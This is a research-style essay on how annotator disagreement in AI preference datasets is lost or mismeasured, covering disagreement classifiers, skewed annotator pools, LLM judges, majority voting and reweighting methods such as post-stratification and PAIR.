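The correlation ρ accounts for annotators' tendency to judge similar responses alike. During training, the researchers based it on the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A. Negative differences work the same way for B. Training moves the model's predicted share of each answer closer to the annotators' actual share.

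Suppose μ_A − μ_B is 0.2 and ρ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.4, the model predicts that 59 percent of annotators will call a tie and about 1 percent will significantly prefer either response. If both are 1.5, it predicts 19 percent ties, with 27 percent significantly preferring A and 21 percent significantly preferring B. The difference in means is the same in both cases, so only the variances distinguish indifference from a split among annotators.

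To find split pairs, the researchers computed |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), where a low value suggests a split. They chose the weight λ using 500 separate examples.

They also used HelpSteer2 to train a simpler model that predicts how many annotators would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. Each WildBench score is the product of this model's predicted shares of 1s and 5s, so a milder split, such as half the annotators rating a response 2 and half rating it 4, scores zero.

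### How well the classifiers find disagreement

The table shows each model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen split pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward models | 0.40–0.49 | 0.48–0.49 |
| Mean and variance, older training method | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, new training method | 0.62 | 0.58 |
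| Predicted shares of each rating | – | 0.65 |

For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as a sign that annotators disagreed. This did slightly worse than guessing, because the gap was often as large when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

The new models are better, but they still miss most of the disagreement. Suppose the best model's scores for split and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width, and 15 percent of all pairs are split. If the developer flags the highest-scoring 15 percent, only about 27 percent of the flagged pairs will be split, and about 73 percent of all split pairs will go unflagged. To catch 90 percent of the split pairs, the developer would have to send almost 80 percent of all pairs to people, which would save very little money.

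Zhang and colleagues read the 50 WildBench prompts that their classifier ranked as most divisive. On 21, the disagreement was over whether the chatbot should comply or refuse. Another eight were ambiguous requests. The top three were a request to describe a person in a photo and estimate their height, a request for a flirtatious fight scene between two video game characters, and a maths problem in an image. The fight scene plausibly divides people by their values, but the maths problem doesn't, since one chatbot attempted it and another said that it couldn't see the image.

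The researchers didn't report how common these disputes were among lower-ranked prompts, so we can't tell how much the classifier concentrated them at the top.

### From missing objections to "settled" labels

A skewed pool affects the classifier through its training labels. Suppose the developer asks four annotators about each reply and labels the prompt "contested" if they don't all agree. The table shows how often prompts like the three village examples would get that label.

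| Prompts like | Annotators from the country | Annotators from the 95/5 pool |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 72% | 31% |
| The affair | 59% | 59% |
| Wolves | 82% | 87% |

A classifier trained on enough of these labels will learn the percentages in the last column. If it predicts "contested" whenever the chance is above 50 percent, it will mark the hunting prompts as settled. That prediction fits its training data, where most of the hunting prompts have unanimous labels.

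Labelling more prompts makes the estimate of 31 percent more precise but no closer to 72 percent, and adding annotators from the same pool didn't help either. The false "settled" labels are concentrated on subjects that matter to villagers, whereas random clicking spreads errors across all subjects. The classifier can therefore learn to treat words such as "deer" and "rifle" as signs of agreement.

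The classifier then applies this to prompts that nobody has labelled. Questions about trapping foxes or shooting crows resemble the hunting prompts, so they are likely to get low scores too. So one skewed batch of labels can affect a whole subject, including questions that even the townspeople would have disagreed about.

Developers usually start from a language model pretrained on a great deal of text, probably including arguments about hunting, so the model may already contain information that the subject is divisive. This could offset the pool's skew on topics with few training labels. On topics with many, however, training rewards the classifier for matching the pool, and any contrary knowledge counts as error.

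Testing won't reveal the problem if the test labels come from the same pool. Suppose half the test prompts are like hunting and half are like the affair, and the classifier ranks every affair prompt as more contested than every hunting prompt. Its AUROC is 0.64 on the pool's labels, about as good as the best real result above, but 0.43 on labels from the whole country, which is worse than guessing. A classifier with the opposite ranking would score 0.57 on the country's labels and 0.36 on the pool's, so a developer relying on the pool's labels would discard the better classifier.

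Zhang and colleagues used no information about their annotators' backgrounds and took their training and test examples from the same datasets. Their results show that a classifier can predict some of the disagreement within a pool, but not whether it would predict disagreement in a different one.

### Disagreement about style

Even with a representative pool, a classifier trained on every kind of disagreement could miss conflicts of values. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of diverging pairs by hand and recorded the causes, sometimes more than one per pair.

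| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Limits on what the model can do | 4% | 4% |

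More than 75 percent of the disagreements involved factors such as length, technical level or an ambiguous request. Conflicts of values are most likely to appear in the safety category and the two categories for disputes about refusals. These categories are fairly common in MultiPref but almost absent from HelpSteer2. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection designed to test harmlessness.

The classifier that ranked the WildBench prompts was trained on HelpSteer2, which has many examples of people disagreeing about length and formatting but very few of people disagreeing about right and wrong. The classifier may therefore be good at finding prompts that invite answers of very different lengths, but unreliable on prompts about moral questions such as smacking or hunting.

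One of its rankings fits this worry. The three prompts it scored as least divisive included a question about how governments could encourage walkable cities in which cars come second to public transport. People in many places argue about restricting cars, but the question takes the goal for granted, and both published responses begin by offering a list of strategies. Annotators could well agree that those responses are helpful, even if they would vote differently on the policy. Another of the three came from a 20-year-old who hated university and was afraid to tell a strict father. People may differ considerably over how much a grown child owes a parent, although an all-American pool might disagree less about this than an international one.

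These are only two prompts, and nobody has measured how the public would divide over the answers. But they do suggest an easy check. Zhang and colleagues categorised only the top 50 prompts in the ranking, and researchers could also read the ones at the bottom.

A developer could also remove the style disputes before training, either by asking annotators for their reasons or by having someone sort the diverging pairs by cause. Sorting is difficult, and even the researchers agreed only moderately well on the categories (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2). Removing style disputes also doesn't supply the villagers' missing judgments, so a classifier trained only on value conflicts among townspeople would still learn that hunting is settled.

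### Telling the classifier who the annotators were

If disagreement depends on the annotators, one possible remedy is to give the classifier their backgrounds along with the text. *Everyone's Voice Matters* tests this on two datasets, one about offensive social media posts and one about everyday social norms. The researchers trained a language model to predict the share of annotators who did not choose the most common label.

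Adding the profiles of all the annotators who had labelled an item didn't improve the predictions, but adding one annotator's profile at a time appeared to help a great deal. For the offensive posts, the mean squared error was 0.086 with the text alone, 0.086 or 0.087 with all the profiles, and 0.033 with a single profile.

This result is strange because the full set of profiles contains everything that a single profile does. The researchers suggest that single profiles may imitate how annotators really work, each without knowledge of the others. They also point out that this method repeats every text once per annotator, which gives the model more training examples. If copies of the same text ended up in both the training and the test data, the model could have memorized the answer. The large gain is therefore weak evidence that demographics help predict disagreement.

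The training pools were also skewed. Annotators of the offensive posts were 82 percent White and 4 percent Black, and 63 percent were liberal and 20 percent conservative. Those who labelled the social norms were 89 percent White. The researchers used the model to predict disagreement for 140 invented profiles, covering every combination of four genders, seven ethnicities and five age ranges. Many of these combinations must have been rare or missing in the training data, so the model had little or no data on which to base those predictions. The profiles also didn't vary in politics, though the pool for the offensive posts leaned liberal.

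Disagreement scores can also miss contested prompts in the dataset on social norms. Annotators guess how many people would agree with a statement, and one possible answer is "controversial". For "It's okay to have abortion", three of the five annotators chose that answer and two chose others, so the item shows disagreement. If all five had chosen "controversial", its disagreement score would have been zero.

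*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) describes a system meant to recover views that a majority vote hides. One part predicts which group a potentially offensive text targets. The other predicts how an annotator will rate the text from 0 to 4, using the annotator's demographics and answers to questions about their experience online. Together, they estimate how members of the targeted group would rate the text.

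The training data had five ratings for each of 97,620 texts. Adding annotators' demographics and survey answers to the text reduced the average error on individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.69, and the error on the variance among an item's annotators from 1.16 to 0.78. Part of the second improvement comes from having information about the five annotators, which a text-only model lacks. Among members of the targeted group, the error on the variance fell from 1.69 to 1.22, still higher than for annotators in general. Fleisig and colleagues say that the targeted group's ratings are harder to predict because its members tend to be underrepresented in the pool, which leaves less training data.

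Their approach suits hate speech, where it is often clear whose view is missing. In a check of 100 texts, the system identified exactly the right target groups 58 percent of the time and had at least a partial match 81 percent of the time. But many contested prompts don't target a group. The parent's question about smacking and the user's question about wolves don't insult anyone, so the system would have no particular group to consult.

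Fleisig and colleagues suggest using the model to find texts that need more ratings from a particular community, rather than to replace recruitment from minority groups. This is sensible because the new ratings can show that the prediction was wrong. *Everyone's Voice Matters* proposes assigning only one or two annotators to texts with low predicted disagreement, which is riskier. If the classifier has wrongly learned that prompts about hunting are uncontested, the developer will collect the fewest labels on those prompts, where more labels might expose the error.

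### When a language model supplies the label

If the classifier marks a settled prompt as contested, the developer only pays for some unnecessary human labels. But if it marks a contested prompt as settled, a language model may supply the only label, and nobody who would object sees it.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues with a widely used judging prompt, a language model judge usually picked a winner even when annotators disagreed about which response was better. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8 percent of pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1 percent of pairs on which they agreed about the better response. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner less often when annotators disagreed (57.3 percent against 64.6 percent), but the difference disappeared on pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses (65.0 percent). Newer judges may call more ties, but these results don't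 justify relying on the judge as a second check.

The judge's choices were also biased. When annotators were divided over whether to comply or refuse, it chose the response that complied in 68 percent of cases and the refusal in 18 percent. When both responses refused, it tended to choose the one that encouraged the user to seek professional help or proposed a solution. Errors like these push the chatbot in the same direction each time, so they don't cancel out over many prompts. The human labels would at least have recorded a split, which a developer could preserve.

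Another developer who chose a different judge might get different labels. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models judge 50,013 pairs of responses. On average, two models agreed on the better response 74 percent of the time. The researchers counted 23 percent of the pairs as disputed, meaning that at least a third of the models that picked a winner chose the less popular response.

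A developer could use a panel like this as a cheap contestedness classifier, with models as the annotators. There is a little evidence that it would find real disagreement. In a study by Cao and colleagues, seven human raters agreed with each other only 57.6 percent of the time on 21 selected cases that had divided the models. But the human-rated cases included only two controls, so the study provides almost no evidence about the prompts a homogeneous panel would miss, which are those where the models agree and people don't. The models' disagreements also seem to be partly about taste. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9 percent of the time on which response had more of a quality such as detail or clarity, but they weighted those qualities differently.

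### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Before using a language model's labels, a developer can check them against people's. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical procedure that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. On each item, check whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators.
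3. Test whether the model does at least nearly as well overall. The developer allows it a small handicap because it is cheaper, for example 0.1 when comparing it with crowdworkers.
4. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it beats at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed. None passed on the tenth, in which experts compared chatbot conversations, the task closest to preference labelling.

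The procedure measures how well a model represents the annotators in the test. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, a model gets a perfect score by always giving the annotators' majority label. If the annotators are all townspeople, a model gets a perfect score by always giving the townspeople's majority label.

In the village example, suppose a language model accepts 100 replies like the one on hunting, each of which 5 percent of townspeople and 80 percent of villagers would reject. With three annotators and a handicap of 0.1, the model would fail only if all three were villagers. It would pass easily with three townspeople, and would be expected to pass even with one townsperson and two villagers. When the developer sets one of those villagers aside, the remaining two annotators usually disagree, so the model and the villager do equally well on most items.

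Calderon and colleagues recognise that majority views can be the wrong standard for subjective tasks, and suggest three changes. A developer can give more weight to items that a single annotator flagged, give more weight to annotators from minority groups, or change the scoring rule so that certain labels count for more. Giving the villagers more weight could change the result in the mixed panels, but none of these changes can help when a panel has no villagers, because there are no labels from them to weight.

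The researchers also warn that a model is less likely to pass when annotators disagree a lot, which they say can alert a developer that the task is subjective. A homogeneous panel can remove that warning, because its members may agree on a subject that divides other people.

### Relabelling the prompts with a second pool

To measure directly how much bias a classifier picks up from its pool, researchers could have a second pool with a different makeup label the same prompts and responses under the same instructions. They could then train one classifier on each pool's labels and test each classifier on both pools' labels. If the pools' makeup matters, each classifier should do worse on the other pool's labels than on new labels from its own, especially on subjects where the groups differ.

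The experiment also needs a control, in which a fresh panel from the first pool labels everything again, to measure how often labels change by chance. With four annotators per prompt, a hunting prompt would switch between settled and contested 43 percent of the time when the developer replaces one panel from the 95/5 pool with another from the same pool. Drawing the new panel from the country as a whole would raise that only to 58 percent.

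No published study seems to have carried out the whole experiment. The closest is *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares two pools' labels for the same items in two preference datasets. The pools often disagreed on individual items, but their labels produced the same ranking of six models. The researchers calculate that a similar change of annotators would have a 0.86 probability of changing a ranking of ten models. A stable leaderboard is therefore poor evidence that the choice of pool doesn't matter, particularly for a developer who needs to sort individual prompts.

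In the main comparison, each pool has only two annotators per item, and the two experts in one pool disagreed 50.1 percent of the time. There is no majority when two annotators disagree, so the researchers had to design their main analysis without relying on one. The study compares which responses people preferred. It does not establish how many prompts would change from settled to contested, or what a classifier trained on either pool would do.

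This gap is partly due to a lack of suitable data. *Whose Gold?* rules out PRISM because no two people in it rated the same conversation, and HelpSteer2 because its standard release contains only combined scores. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) keeps only the three annotations that agree most on each item, so a classifier trained on it would have little of the original disagreement to learn from.

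Researchers could try a cheaper version with Goyal and colleagues' dataset of online comments, which three separate pools rated. Five ratings per comment from each pool are too few to show whether a particular comment is contested, but the dataset should be large enough to test whether a classifier trained on disagreement in the control pool predicts disagreement in the African American and LGBTQ pools as well as it does in the control pool. Worse predictions for those two pools would be good evidence that the pool matters, but equally good predictions would be harder to interpret because the screening test may have made the three pools more alike.

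## Whose disagreements never reach the training data?

Suppose a villager would reject a chatbot's claim that hunting deer for sport is always wrong. Her objection can be lost in five ways before anyone trains a model. The developer may never recruit her, or may recruit her but give her other items to label. A quality check may remove her from the pool. If she passes, the other annotators may outvote her, or the developer may delete the item because people disagreed about it. The later losses are easier to detect because by then she has given a label that somebody could have kept.

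### Who is in the pools

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares three preference datasets: Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless"), PRISM, and the paper's own Community Alignment, from Meta. The number of countries in PRISM comes from *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026). A dash marks a missing figure.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
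|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | – | 75 | 5 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators in samples balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | none | 473 (US and UK) | 2,215 (all five countries) |
| Median comparisons per annotator | – | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

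PRISM covers by far the most countries, but most of them have few participants. The United States and the United Kingdom supply at least 473 participants, so the other 73 countries average at most 14 each. Community Alignment has many more participants per country, but covers only the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

Education and politics are harder to compare. Community Alignment based annotators' hourly pay on their country and level of education, so it had data on their education. But it balanced its samples only on age, gender and ethnicity.

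Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) publish a more detailed breakdown for a smaller dataset in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific and aimed for a balance of ages and political views, but 73 percent were 40 or younger and only 4 percent were over 60. About 54 percent were liberal or fairly liberal, and 19 percent were conservative or fairly conservative.

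HH and Community Alignment both come from AI companies, but the people who label data for those companies' current products may be quite different from the people who annotated these two datasets. The current pools are mostly undocumented, so they could include groups missing from the public datasets.

### Groups known to be missing

Some groups are demonstrably absent from annotator pools. Community Alignment has no annotators from Nigeria, Indonesia or Japan, because the team recruited in five other countries. Its languages are English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, so an Indian who reads only Tamil could hardly have taken part. PRISM includes people from many more countries, but someone who reads no English couldn't have judged 99 percent of its comparisons.

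Several pools that published their annotators' ages include no children. The age bands start at 18 in the studies by Ali and colleagues and Chua and colleagues, and Goyal and colleagues recruited only adults. If pools like these labelled the earlier reply about reading a teenager's messages, parents could object to it but teenagers couldn't. This matters if the reference population is the chatbot's users and some of them are under 18, but not if the developer only wants to describe a country's adults.

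The evidence is weaker for small religious communities and disabled people. The demographic table that Ali and colleagues publish has no entry for religion or disability, so readers can't tell from it whether such people took part. Even a random sample, though, would include little input from a small group. If one person in a thousand belongs to a particular faith, a sample of 1,095 people has a one-in-three chance of including no members. If it included one, she would rate five of the 1,761 items, and the rest would have no label from anyone of her faith.

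An annotator pool can also represent a country well overall but leave out one of its regions. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about the special privileges of the Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and indigenous peoples. Nationally, 49 percent supported the privileges and 48 percent preferred equal treatment. But 73 percent of Malay respondents supported them, while 65 percent of respondents from East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. If a developer filled a Malaysian quota with only Malays, a near tie would look like a clear majority, with pairwise disagreement of about 0.39 instead of 0.50.

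### Disagreement inside a community

A pool that matches the country's population can still hide disagreements within a minority group, because few items get labels from two of its members. If one annotator in eight is Black and three people label each post, only about 4 percent of posts will have two or more Black annotators.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of disagreement directly by asking members of three communities about reclaimed slurs, insults that some members of the targeted group now use among themselves with pride or affection. Six Black annotators labelled 100 posts containing the n-word, six LGBTQIA+ annotators labelled 100 with the f-word, and nine women labelled 100 with the b-word. For each post, they said whether the slur was derogatory and whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech. They answered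 the reporting question twice, first imagining that the post's author belonged to the community and then that the author didn't. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

| Slur | Is it derogatory? | Report it if the author is an insider? | Report it if the author is an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| f-word | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| b-word | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Annotators who shared an identity still disagreed. A developer who adds one Black annotator to each panel therefore gets one person's view of the n-word, and another Black annotator might have given the opposite label.

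The −0.06 needs careful interpretation, because near-unanimity also pulls alpha towards zero, and annotators generally wanted more of the n-word posts reported when they imagined an outsider writing them. Conflicting values are also only part of the reason for the low scores. One post said that women "want a lemonade moment so bad", which one annotator took as a reference to Beyoncé and another found meaningless. Some annotators also struggled to guess an author's intentions from the text alone.

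The groups are also small enough for one unusual annotator to change alpha considerably. Chance and colleagues recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, so their annotators knew far more about AI than most people do. The researchers don't claim that their results generalize. The study is good evidence that people within a community disagree, but we can't use it to estimate how many Black Americans would take each side.

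### Items and answers that dissenters never see

Adding a villager to the annotator pool doesn't capture their disagreement about a reply on hunting if somebody else labels that reply. In HH and PRISM, only one person labelled each prompt. HH's 115 annotators made an average of nearly 1,500 comparisons each. Researchers can see that a prompt in HH has only one label, but they can't know what the other 114 annotators would have chosen.

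Using three annotators per item reduces this problem but does not remove it. Chua and colleagues randomly assigned three of their 20 Malaysian participants to each prompt. If five of the 20 would object to a response, there is a 40 percent chance that none of those five will see it.

Filters can also remove a prompt before anybody labels it. Jiang and colleagues limited their source to English requests that a filter classified as non-toxic, which makes sense for a study of creative and open-ended writing. But a developer who used the same filter to look for contested prompts would probably lose some of the most divisive ones. This loss is easy to measure if the unfiltered collection still exists.

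Sometimes annotators see a prompt but not the answer they would have preferred. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want the chatbot to offer comfort through the user's faith, and others would want a secular answer. If annotators see only secular responses, their labels can't show this disagreement. Similarly, a choice between two replies that both condemn smacking can't show who approves of it.

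To find out how often this happens, the researchers first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and, for each one, chose between a balanced response, two responses that leaned towards opposite values, and a Llama model's default answer. The main analysis used two contrasts from the World Values Survey. One sets traditional and religious values against secular ones, and the other sets economic and physical security against individual self-expression. In every country, people's choices clustered around the balanced middle, but a substantial number leaned in each direction.

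The team then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and only 41 percent of people's preference scores fell within the range the models covered. When a model generated four responses to a prompt in the usual way, on average only 15 percent of the sets included a traditional answer, and 30 percent included one that emphasised security. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent. Community Alignment uses responses generated in this way.

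PRISM may capture less disagreement than its range of participants suggests. According to Chua and colleagues, PRISM shows that people's preferences are subjective and depend on context. But Zhang, Milli and colleagues trained models on PRISM's original responses, using a language model to pick whichever response better matched a chosen value, and the models hardly moved towards that value. When they used more varied responses to the same prompts, the fine-tuned models beat the original models in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. The test used no human preferences, so the failure with PRISM's responses came from their similarity rather than from who the participants were.

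The 41 percent figure probably exaggerates the mismatch between people and models. The main analysis excluded every case where a participant chose the default Llama answer, so it gave less weight to people who were happy with an ordinary chatbot reply. A language model also classified the answers, and it was right 80 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the language and type of value, on the responses the team had selected and labelled for the survey.

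An annotator's choice alone can't show that the answer they wanted was missing, but a written reason can. Annotators explained 44 percent of their choices in Community Alignment, so a religious annotator could have written that none of the responses mentioned faith. Chua and colleagues let participants reject all three responses, which would also show that a preferred answer was missing.

Annotators can also decline to label an item they have seen. In the study of reclaimed slurs, they left nearly 12 percent of the required answers about the b-word blank. One annotator was uncomfortable judging posts that also mentioned groups they didn't belong to, and others found posts where the word referred to a dog. These blanks at least show which labels are missing, though they don't always show why.

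### Screened out or outvoted

Screening out careless workers can also remove sincere dissenters. Ali and colleagues dropped about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes, or giving the same rating on all five questions about a response. Other researchers can check whether such rules removed sincere dissenters only if a team publishes the labels it excluded, as the DICES team did.

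Annotators who pass the checks can still be outvoted. Suppose 35 percent of the country would reject the reply that smacking is always wrong, and three randomly chosen adults label it. In 44 percent of panels, exactly one person will reject the reply, and a majority vote will record it as acceptable. If the developer publishes only the winning label, nobody can distinguish this result from a unanimous one. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 first released their data this way and later released the individual labels as well.

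*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts. In the test set they disagreed on 950 posts, and on 405 of those (42.6 percent) they were divided only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

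The researchers argue that disagreement is concentrated at the boundary between "offensive" and "hate speech" because people differ over where offence becomes hatred. The evidence for a concentration is modest. This boundary accounts for 43 percent of disputed posts, compared with about 33 percent if each pair of labels were equally likely to cause a dispute. In the other 57 percent, at least one annotator saw nothing wrong with the post, which is arguably a bigger disagreement. The researchers' significance test shows that posts with the majority label "offensive" were disputed more often (68 percent) than those labelled "hate speech" (51 percent) or "normal" (36 percent). That would be likely anyway, because "offensive" is the middle category and annotators can depart from it in both directions.

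HateXplain also records which words annotators highlighted as reasons for their labels. Annotators who disagreed at this boundary highlighted much the same words as those who agreed, so most of them had probably read the post. But if a post contains one slur, even a careless reader is likely to highlight it. The dataset doesn't include annotators' backgrounds, so researchers can find the outvoted labels but can't tell who gave them or whether they reflect different values.

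Muhumuza and colleagues also trained a classifier on the majority labels. It matched those labels on 80 percent of the posts that annotators agreed on and 58 percent of the disputed ones. Training on the vote split, so that a two-to-one vote counted as two-thirds and one-third, made almost no difference. A version that learned each annotator's labeling habits separately did slightly worse on disputed posts, at 55 percent. But the test counted the majority label as correct, so a model was marked wrong whenever it predicted the outvoted annotator's label. These scores therefore can't show whether the other training methods preserved minority views.

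Merging can discard popular answers as well as unpopular ones. A user in Malaysia who asks when the country became independent could reasonably be told 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. Chua and colleagues let their participants accept as many responses as they liked. On 79 percent of the 107 prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants, so keeping only one would discard an answer that most of the panel accepted.

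Chua and colleagues link this to Malaysia's cultural diversity, but the number is weak evidence for that. Participants accepted 65 percent of the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had more than one response with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because some defended the losing answers on local or cultural grounds.

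### What merging does to the trained model

Ali and colleagues trained models on labels merged in different ways. The labels came from participants who rated responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each response for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

The paper reports that men rated the responses "18% less toxic" than women did, which is an odds ratio of 0.82. If half of the women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45 percent of otherwise similar men would agree. For emotional awareness, the odds ratio was 1.27 for conservatives compared with liberals and 1.44 for Black participants compared with white participants. If the comparison group's rate were 50 percent, the rate would be about 56 percent for conservatives and 59 percent for Black participants. Neither politics nor ethnicity significantly predicted toxicity ratings. Every prompt was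 about gender, so the gap between men and women could be smaller on other subjects.

The researchers fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on ratings from different groups. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. The method of combining everyone's ratings seemed to matter more. The table shows how far the average toxicity score fell compared with the original models.

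| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rating chosen at random | 0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as using only unanimous ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But the datasets also differed in size. Keeping every rating gave the models 5,475 labels, while majority voting gave them 1,761, one per response. Raters disagreed on about 85 percent of responses, so the unanimity rule would have left only about 260. The small amount of data could largely explain the poor result for unanimous ratings.

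Averaging is the most informative comparison because it also produces only one label per response. It did almost as well as keeping all the ratings, even though it hides who disagreed. This suggests that information about how strongly people felt helped the models, and that the training data didn't have to include the disagreement itself. Majority voting did little better than picking one person at random, perhaps because three people choosing from five ratings often all choose differently, and the researchers broke these ties at random.

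Toxicity is also a narrow outcome, because a lower score doesn't mean a model represents the outvoted raters any better. All seven models were "uncensored" versions without the usual safety training, so their toxicity had plenty of room to fall. Two experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scoring on only 50 responses, with 85 percent agreement. The experiment gives developers a reason to avoid majority voting on five-point ratings, but it didn't test whether any of these methods helps a model recognise contested prompts.

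### Deleted because people disagreed

Deleting an example because annotators disagreed removes the prompt along with the dissenting label. The original release of HelpSteer2 had about 10,000 examples and left out those with high disagreement, as Zhang and colleagues point out in *Diverging Preferences*. Their own version, which includes all the annotations, has about 12,000 pairs. If these exclusions account for the whole difference, the original release left out roughly one pair in six.

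Researchers can study those disputes only because the dataset's creators kept the individual labels and agreed to release them. From the original release alone, researchers could have learned that the creators had removed high-disagreement examples, but not which prompts were missing or what people had disagreed about.

A developer may have good reasons to delete disputed items. Some contain errors or unclear requests, and a reward model that gives each response a single score can't represent a split. But deleting them makes the remaining data look far more settled than the population is. Suppose a developer has many prompts like the one about hunting, asks four adults from the whole country about each reply, and deletes every item on which they disagree. This removes 72 percent of the items. In 98 percent of the rest, all four people accept the reply, although more than a quarter of the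 country would reject it.

A developer who recruits more villagers but keeps the deletion rule will end up with fewer prompts about hunting than one who recruits hardly any. With the pool of 95 percent townspeople, the same rule would delete only 31 percent of the hunting items, because there would be fewer villagers to object.

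## Can weighting, recruitment or simulated annotators correct the estimate?

Weighting can remove much of the error when the pool includes at least a few typical members of the under-represented group. If nobody from the group is in the pool, the developer has to recruit some members or estimate how they would answer.

### Weighting the labels

Survey researchers correct skewed samples with post-stratification, which gives each person a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the earlier example, villagers are 30 percent of the country and 5 percent of the pool, so each villager gets a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6. Each townsperson gets 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74.

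Suppose 95 townspeople and five villagers all label the hunting reply. The unweighted rejection rate will average 8.75 percent. Weighting raises that average to 27.5 percent, the true national figure.

However, the result now depends heavily on five people, each of whom can move the national estimate by six percentage points. Survey researchers approximate the effective sample size by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here that gives 100²/231.6, so the 100 annotators provide about as much information as 43 randomly chosen adults.

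Weighting adds random error to the estimate for the affair reply without removing any bias, because townspeople and villagers reject that reply at the same rate. For the hunting reply, weighting raises the effective sample size from less than six to about 64, because the bias it removes is much larger than the random error it adds.

These figures assume that all 100 annotators label every prompt. With four annotators per prompt, 81 percent of panels contain no villager, and weighting has no effect in those panels because all four townspeople get the same weight. In a panel with one villager, that person has 73 percent of the weight and almost decides the result alone. If the developer rescales the weights within each panel, villagers average only 14 percent of the weight instead of 30.

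Weighting works better across many similar prompts. If four people label each of 1,000 prompts about hunting, villagers will supply about 200 of the 4,000 labels. The weighted rejection rate should then be close to 27.5 percent, and a classifier trained on the weighted labels could learn that rate. A classifier could not learn it from whether each panel split, because most panels have no villager whose label could cause a split. If the same five villagers supplied all 200 labels, a classifier trained on the weighted labels would learn the views of those five rather than those of villagers in general.

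If the pool has no villagers at all, their weight would be 0.30/0, which is undefined.

### Copying labels

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* tests a simple way to use such weights in training. PAIR copies the labels of under-represented annotators until each group's share of the labels roughly matches its share of the population.

The researchers started with 3,000 tweets, each labeled by 12 real annotators, and simulated a population split equally between two types of people. Type A is 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive, and type B is more likely by the same amount. If half the original annotators called a tweet offensive and the shift is 20 points, a type A annotator has a 30 percent chance of doing so and a type B annotator has a 70 percent chance.

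| Training set | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Skewed | 6 | 3 |
| More skewed | 9 | 3 |
| Corrected with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model, on each set. They measured calibration as the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet is offensive and the share of the original annotators who called it offensive. Training on the skewed sets made calibration worse, and it worsened further as the two types moved further apart. Training on the corrected set gave about the same calibration as training on the representative one.

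F1, which depends only on the model's yes-or-no answers, barely differed between the four sets. Rejection rates of 9 percent and 27.5 percent both lead to the answer "accept", but they imply very different levels of disagreement. Calibration is therefore more relevant than F1 for estimating contestedness.

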